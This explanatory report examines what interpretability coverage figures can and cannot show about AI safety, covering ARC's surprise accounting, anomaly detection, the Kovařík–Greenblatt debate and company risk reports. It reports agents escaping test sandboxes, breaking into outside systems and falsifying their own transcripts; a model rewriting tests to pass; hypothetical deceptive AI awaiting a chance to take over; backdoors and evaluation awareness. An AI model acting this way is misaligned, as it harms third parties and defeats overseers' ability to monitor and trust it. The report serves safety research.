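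ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which rest on the assumption that there is no pattern unless someone points one out. They give a best guess that is open to revision, instead of a guarantee. For the models that find the largest number, such an explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, an overlooked pattern can make the estimate wrong.

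To score these explanations, ARC counts surprise in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. Then

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the number of things that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. It corresponds to proof length, and the remaining surprise corresponds to tightness. Both are measured in bits, so researchers can add them.

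ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Here are four attempts to explain why:

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
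| The AND and OR gates follow a pattern too | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as unpredictable as a coin toss. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR gate reduces the surprise to 0.415 bits per input. The complete explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and the OR gate always outputs TRUE.

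The claim "the circuit always outputs TRUE" has 100% coverage in all four rows. Surprise accounting measures how much of the reason behind the claim someone has found. ARC also compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If the two match, that suggests it is time to stop looking, because there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

By this standard, a table of answers is sometimes acceptable. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a table of those facts may have the lowest total of any explanation.

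### Three small networks from AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases for full explanations. ARC's *AlgZoo* discusses three of them, which take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest. To explain such a network, ARC looks for a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, derived from the weights rather than from running the network on examples. Surprise accounting tests whether the estimate reflects full understanding. A less demanding test is whether the estimate is as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

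| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not understood |

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second largest is simply the smaller one. ARC showed that the difference between the smallest network's two logits always has the form

difference = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

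where a₀ and a₁ are positive but change between six regions of possible inputs. In four of the regions, it is enough for the right one of the two to be larger. In the other two, they have to be equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The small mismatch slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers, which leads to an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. The measured rate is very close to this. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to give an equally good estimate.

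ARC calculates the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four regions
- 22 bits for the near-equality in two regions, at 11 bits each.

The remaining surprise is close to zero, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied, but did not measure that amount separately.

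Checking every region would not count as full understanding in a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Even for the 32-parameter network, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimates are about as efficient as sampling.

ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons in the 432-parameter network do. Several of them track the largest number so far with one position left out. This helps because when that position holds the largest number, the result is the second largest. In the sequence 3, 9, 5, for example, leaving out the 9 gives 5, and leaving out either of the other numbers gives 9. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

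The hand-built network has high coverage but does not explain the trained network. Its accuracy is 99% and the trained network's is 95.3%, so both must give the same, correct answer on at least 94.3% of inputs. But the hand-built network has 22 neurons to the trained network's 16, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to its own. Eleven of the trained network's neurons have dense connections, and small errors in the approximations add up, so ARC has no good estimate of the trained network's accuracy from its weights.

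ARC set a public challenge to find a method for this network that estimates as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Since one estimate could be right by luck, entrants can test their method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

The progress ARC has reported since then is on networks with random weights. One example is Wu and colleagues' sample-free method for wide MLPs. They conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any other estimation method if it is given a record of training. In a contest ARC runs with the platform AIcrowd, entrants have to predict each neuron's average activation. The contest also starts with random networks because trained networks, though the ultimate goal, are "remarkably hard", according to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

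## What coverage figures can support in safety claims

Coverage is good evidence for some claims about a model's safety and almost no evidence for others. The table sets out four common claims.

| Claim | What coverage contributes | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation is better than another | Direct evidence, if both explanations took the same test | A difference larger than chance, and the size of each explanation |
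| The model contains a dangerous mechanism | Very little, because one clear case is enough | Evidence that the model uses the mechanism and that it can do harm |
| Dangerous behaviour is rarer than some rate in stated use | An upper limit, which can't be lower than the share of mismatches | A complete list of real inputs, a random sample and a reliable test for danger |
| The model contains no dangerous mechanism | Very little | An account of every part on every possible input, checked for danger |

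### Comparing two explanations

Suppose that researchers test two explanations on the same 1,000 inputs. Explanation A matches the model on 943 of them and explanation B on 951. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, which is larger than the gap of 0.8 points. But the inputs on which both match or both fail don't help to choose between them. Only the inputs on which the results differ matter, and the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of their number:

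| Only A matches | Only B matches | Difference | Standard error | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 3.5 | B is probably better on such inputs |
| 10 | 18 | 8 | 5.3 | The difference could easily be chance |

One explanation may have clearly higher coverage than another because it is larger, or because its better agreement with the model on prose outweighs its worse agreement on risky requests. A safety team would therefore also want to compare the explanations' sizes and their coverage on each type of input.

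Comparisons between different models are less reliable. Bushnaq (2024) points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although both are 0.5 nats.

### Showing that a dangerous mechanism is present

An explanation that covers only 1% of a model's behaviour could still reveal a backdoor, a mechanism that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that researchers had trained to have backdoors and other hidden behaviours. Comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the model before this training helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The auditor did not need to know what share of the model the neurons explained. However, these models did contain hidden behaviours, and the auditor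 had an earlier version for comparison.

It is harder to show that a model uses the information researchers have found in it. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), information can be present in the activations without affecting the output. Even when changing the activations that carry it changes the output, the reason may be unrelated to that information.

Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint that an expert had chosen a certain option. That option was always wrong. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing it by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models had to explain their choice, they rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether they still used the hint internally while writing the explanation.

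In the strongest case, a direction in the activations predicted which option the hint had named with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). Changing the activity along that direction affected the output more than changing it along a comparable random direction. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure with scrambled labels, so the new direction no longer reflected the hinted option. Changing the activity along this new direction still produced 61% to 76% of the original effect, so most of that effect was not good evidence that the model used the hint.

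A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the changes to its activations differed in size from those in the control. Eftekharizadeh also warns that the failures leave use of the hint "not established" rather than ruled out, because a model could use it in a way that nobody tested.

Finally, the mechanism has to be dangerous. A feature that fires on questions about weapons may be part of how the model refuses to answer them.

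### Showing that dangerous behaviour is rare

This claim concerns what the model does, so researchers can support it without any explanation. They can test a random sample of real inputs, and if they find no failures in n inputs, the 3/n bound applies. An explanation offers an indirect route:

rate of danger in the model ≤ rate of danger in the explanation's outputs + share of mismatches

Coverage can limit how often a model produces dangerous outputs if the tolerance is strict enough that a harmless output never counts as a match for a dangerous one. If an explanation never produces a dangerous output and has a coverage of 99.9%, the model produces dangerous outputs on at most one in 1,000 inputs. To lower that limit to one in a million, researchers would need to test about three million inputs without finding a mismatch. With that many inputs, they could look for dangerous outputs directly.

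Checking a model indirectly, by comparing it with an explanation, can still help if the explanation is simple enough for researchers to prove that it never does anything dangerous. A program can then compare the model's outputs with the explanation's, which is easier than judging whether each output is harmful.

Researchers need a complete list of the inputs that a coverage figure is meant to describe. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, Anthropic discovered that the scan had missed other transcripts with internet access. It scanned these and found a fourth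 incident. Anthropic was looking for incidents rather than estimating a rate, but a rate calculated from the first scan would have left out the missed transcripts and the fourth incident.

The records also have to be accurate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their closed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications, and METR could not rule out having missed better ones.

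The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to eventually use its sample-free estimates for this kind of claim. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes a plan in which software would record structure as training adds it to the model, then use that record to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was low enough.

This plan would still need a sample of real inputs, because nobody can work out from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help. The researcher considers this acceptable because, although training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers or even to fool them, nothing has shaped users' questions in that way. ARC has so far spent little time on real data.

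### Showing that a dangerous mechanism is absent

To rule out dangerous mechanisms, researchers would have to explain the whole model, including what it does on untested inputs. They would also have to show that the explanation describes the model's real mechanisms, and to recognise any that are dangerous.

Behaviour alone can be misleading. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The training lowered the models' scores on questions about it, but most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The explanation "the model no longer knows this" could therefore have high coverage on such questions and still be false.

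Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, is more optimistic about explaining whole models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In an older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% were.

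If he is right, complete explanations are a more realistic goal than many researchers thought. But understanding a given share of a model's neurons doesn't mean being able to predict the same share of its behaviour. ARC's researcher argues that checking neurons one at a time would never reveal a plan to deceive, because such a plan would exist only in how the neurons work together.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, responds to Goodfire by asking which prompts the evidence comes from. One of the results under discussion is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its loss by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that would be an increase of 0.058 nats per token. The increase might be spread evenly, or it might come from one token in a hundred, each with a loss 5.8 nats higher. In the second case, the model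 would give those tokens about 1/330 of their former probability.

Scrambled code is also a theoretical obstacle. According to ARC's researcher, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from the finished code than from running it. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, no feasible inspection of the finished model would reveal a hidden mechanism. Because of this worst case, ARC wants to observe the training process as well as the finished model.

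Compact proofs give guarantees for every input, but so far they guarantee only the accuracy of very small models, and accuracy is a much simpler property than safety.

### "99.9% is explained, so the model is safe"

This inference needs several premises besides the figure:

- The 99.9% is a share of requests, and the test inputs represent real use.
- The explained behaviour is harmless.
- The unexplained behaviour is harmless too.

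Suppose the first premise holds and a service handles a billion requests a day. A million requests a day are then unexplained. These may involve nothing worse than odd word choices, but we can't tell from the coverage figure. Replies to the explained requests can also be harmful. If a model gives instructions for making a weapon, and the explanation correctly predicts that it will, the request counts as explained.

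| | Requests a day | Share with a harmful reply (invented) | Harmful replies a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 999 million | 1 in a million | 999 |
| Unexplained | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

In this example, a harmful reply is 100 times more likely on an unexplained request, but about 90% of the harmful replies are explained. Raising coverage to 100% would not prevent any harmful replies. To prevent them, someone has to read the explanation, recognise that it predicts harmful replies, and change the model.

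The figure of a million also depends on what the 99.9% measures. If it is the share of tokens that match, and a typical reply has 500 tokens, the replacement model would reproduce about 61% of replies in full, assuming independent errors. About 390 million replies a day would then contain at least one mismatch, though many of these mismatches would be trivial. If the 99.9% is a fraction of loss recovered, it can't be converted into a number of requests.

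### The exchange between Kovařík and Greenblatt

Vojtěch Kovařík, an AI safety researcher, argued that the percentage of loss explained can't guarantee safety, however high it is. He imagined a superintelligent AI that behaves like a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to take over the world. The explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" would account for 100% of the loss on any data without such a chance, yet using the AI would be fatal. Since nobody can tell which inputs matter, Kovařík concluded that an explanation would have to cover all possible inputs to rule out such an AI.

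He made one exception, for running the explanation in place of the AI. An actual helpful assistant would then do the work, without the hidden behaviour. But users would have to accept the replacement model's performance, which can be far worse than the original's.

Another commenter replied that researchers hope to read the explanation and find the part that checks whether a takeover is possible, and that they do not expect a warning from the percentage itself.

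Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on causal scrubbing, argued that a readable explanation of most of the loss would be an impressive achievement for tasks that people can't already write an algorithm for. If an explanation accounted for 99.9% of the loss on the training data, and a method like causal scrubbing confirmed that it matched how the model works, he thought researchers would probably understand nearly everything interesting the model had learned. This would probably include any mechanism for deception, because in the usual accounts a deceptive AI thinks about its situation on a fairly large share of inputs.

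Greenblatt accepted that the missing 0.1% could still be fatal. The danger could also come from something else, such as an inserted backdoor. Kovařík agreed that the percentage is useful for tracking progress. He had originally claimed that it isn't a good metric, but he softened this to say that it isn't enough for guarantees.

Whether Greenblatt's argument works depends on what the dangerous mechanism does on ordinary inputs:

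| Mechanism | Effect on ordinary inputs | Would an explanation of nearly all the loss have to include it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model works out how to seem helpful, as part of a plan | It produces the helpful answers | Probably |
| The model checks every input for a chance to act, but finds none | No effect on the answers | Not necessarily |
| One rare phrase triggers a backdoor | No effect | No |

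In the first case, the model performs well because of the plan, so an explanation without the plan would leave out much of the cause of the low loss. Greenblatt's argument works best for this kind of deception.

In the second case, the model does check its situation on every input, but leaving this check out of the explanation would not raise the loss. Causal scrubbing might not reveal the omission either, because if the check is negative on every available input, swapping in its result from another input changes nothing.

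Published explanations are also far from meeting Greenblatt's condition. Their highest scores, such as the 98.2% for GPT-4, come from much easier tests.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection would treat behaviour that an explanation doesn't cover as a warning sign. If researchers know why a model does well on ordinary inputs, they could flag any input where it seems to do well for a different reason.

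Suppose that a model has the job of fixing bugs so that a program passes its tests. It normally corrects the program, but on one occasion it rewrites the tests so that they always pass. The result looks equally good in both cases, but the mechanism is different. A detector would work roughly as follows:

1. Collect inputs on which people trust the model's behaviour.
2. Find an explanation of why the model does well on them.
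3. On each new input, check whether the same explanation accounts for the output.
4. If it doesn't, block the output or send it to a person for review.

In its post on competing with sampling, the Alignment Research Center describes formal-language explanations that may be as large as the network and as hard for people to understand. An algorithm would use these explanations, so people would not necessarily have to read them. This avoids having to read and judge the explained part, but it makes the choice of trusted inputs more important. If the model already rewrites tests in some of the trusted examples, the detector will classify this as normal.

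The method also needs a way to tell mechanisms apart on a single input, and it has to do so before the output causes harm. And it needs very high coverage, because every ordinary request that the explanation fails to account for causes a false alarm:

| Coverage of ordinary requests | False alarms per billion requests |
|---|---|
| 94.3% | 57 million |
| 99.9% | 1 million |
| 99.9999% | 1,000 |

If one person can review 200 flagged requests a day, reviewing a million false alarms in a day would take 5,000 people. A coverage figure is therefore useful for estimating how many false alarms the detector would raise, but not how many dangerous outputs it would miss.

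ARC has long been interested in this method but now treats it as optional. An ARC researcher writes that the idea sounds sensible in English, but that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". If it worked, it would solve both deception and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Many people at ARC are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the work aside while it studies why models reach a low loss.

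Some experiments have tested parts of the idea. Huang and colleagues successfully predicted which of a model's answers were right, which is encouraging for step 3, but their method needs a known mechanism, and they did not test it on deceptive models. Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, these neurons respond to known kinds of harm, while an anomaly detector is meant to catch unfamiliar ones.

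### Interpretability in system cards and risk reports

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests of a new model, and some also publish risk reports, which argue for a judgement about the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that interpretability might eventually add to these documents. He wrote that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules) and work out what dangerous knowledge a model has.

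Developers have mostly used interpretability to investigate particular behaviours. A common concern is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and may behave better because of it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind names Anthropic's study of this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as work that influenced him. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their written descriptions of activations to find cases of evaluation awareness that the model did not mention. Because the training of their method does not directly reward accurate descriptions, they checked these findings with other methods.

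This evidence supports the second kind of claim in the table, that something is present. Developers can make that claim without a coverage figure, but they would need much more to conclude that a model has no other hidden beliefs.

Anthropic reported that its interpretability tools connected awareness of a test to something the model did in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its most capable models, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This percentage is easy to mistake for coverage. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic got it. An investigator with the tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. The percentage is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more.

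The tools found evidence of one particular state in 43% of the audit transcripts. A score of 1 means that the tools did not detect the state, but it could still have been present in the model. If the tools caught only half of the cases and raised no false alarms, the true share would be 86%. If a third of the detections were wrong and the tools missed nothing, it would be 29%. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

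Anthropic's risk reports rest on many kinds of evidence. The *Risk Report* of February 2026 combines expectations from earlier models with an assessment of the current one, and the *Alignment Risk Update* of April 2026 adds monitoring of the training process and tests of abilities such as keeping secrets. The *Risk Report* of August 2026 makes eight main claims, none of which is about how much of the model anyone has explained. One of them is that the model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment (goals its developers did not intend) that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed.

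Anthropic says in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. An average coverage figure would do little to reduce the second uncertainty.

The overall judgements are in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic changed the rating because models' behaviour in recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, not because it had a new estimate of how well anyone understood the models.

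Interpretability seems to have played no part in the published investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and their evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's own 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them in either. METR could not question the main model involved. OpenAI does publish interpretability research, so these findings concern this one investigation and not the company's work in general.

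### The move away from full explanation

Two leading interpretability teams no longer treat a full explanation as their main near-term goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly, using experiments to measure progress.

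Lindsey gave similar reasons for the change at Anthropic a year later. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need for practical tools had become more urgent. Developers often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

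Anthropic's team now works on monitors that read a model's activations and on finding the causes of specific incidents. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

For such a monitor, the useful figures are the share of bad behaviour it catches and the share of ordinary behaviour it flags by mistake. It can be useful even if it explains almost nothing else about the model. But developers can measure how much it catches only on bad behaviour they already know about or have deliberately created, so unfamiliar failures remain a problem here too.

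### What a usable coverage report must disclose

A reader can't interpret a coverage figure without knowing the settings used to measure it. The example below uses the stratified sample of prose, code and risky requests, with some invented details.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and parts replaced | Version 2.1; all MLPs replaced, attention heads left running |
| Treatment of errors | No corrections added back to the activations |
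| Behaviour and tolerance | Most likely next token, which has to be identical |
| Population of inputs | All requests in October, except from customers who do not allow storage (12% of use) |
| Unit and selection | One random token position per request; separate random samples from three strata |
| Weights | Prose 90%, code 9.9%, risky requests 0.1% |
| Coverage | 94.3%, with a margin of error of 1.6 points |
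| Results by group | Prose 96% (500 inputs), code 80% (300), risky requests 10% (200) |
| Score of a simple rule | 48%, for a rule based on the last seven tokens |
| Size of the explanation | 40,000 parts, of which people have read 600 |
| Search for failures | 10,000 attempts per input on 50 inputs; worst cases in an appendix |

If the figure is a fraction of loss recovered, the report also has to give the original, baseline and replacement losses, and describe how the researchers obtained the baseline. Bushnaq thought many people outside the field did not realise how much performance a model loses when an autoencoder replaces its activations. Readers can work this out from the raw losses.

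Readers also need to know what the researchers decided before they saw the results. Someone who tries 20 explanations, baselines or sets of inputs and publishes the best score will usually overstate coverage. Eftekharizadeh sets a good example by developing a test on one part of the data, settling the remaining choices on another, and analysing the final part only once. Eftekharizadeh also reports the methods that failed during development.

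Some details may be too sensitive to publish, such as users' conversations or inputs that reliably make a safety monitor fail, but outside reviewers could still check them. For its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic gave METR and an internal review team more evidence than it published. Each wrote a review of how confident it was in the report's conclusions. Both agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the level of risk but questioned parts of the argument and the evidence.
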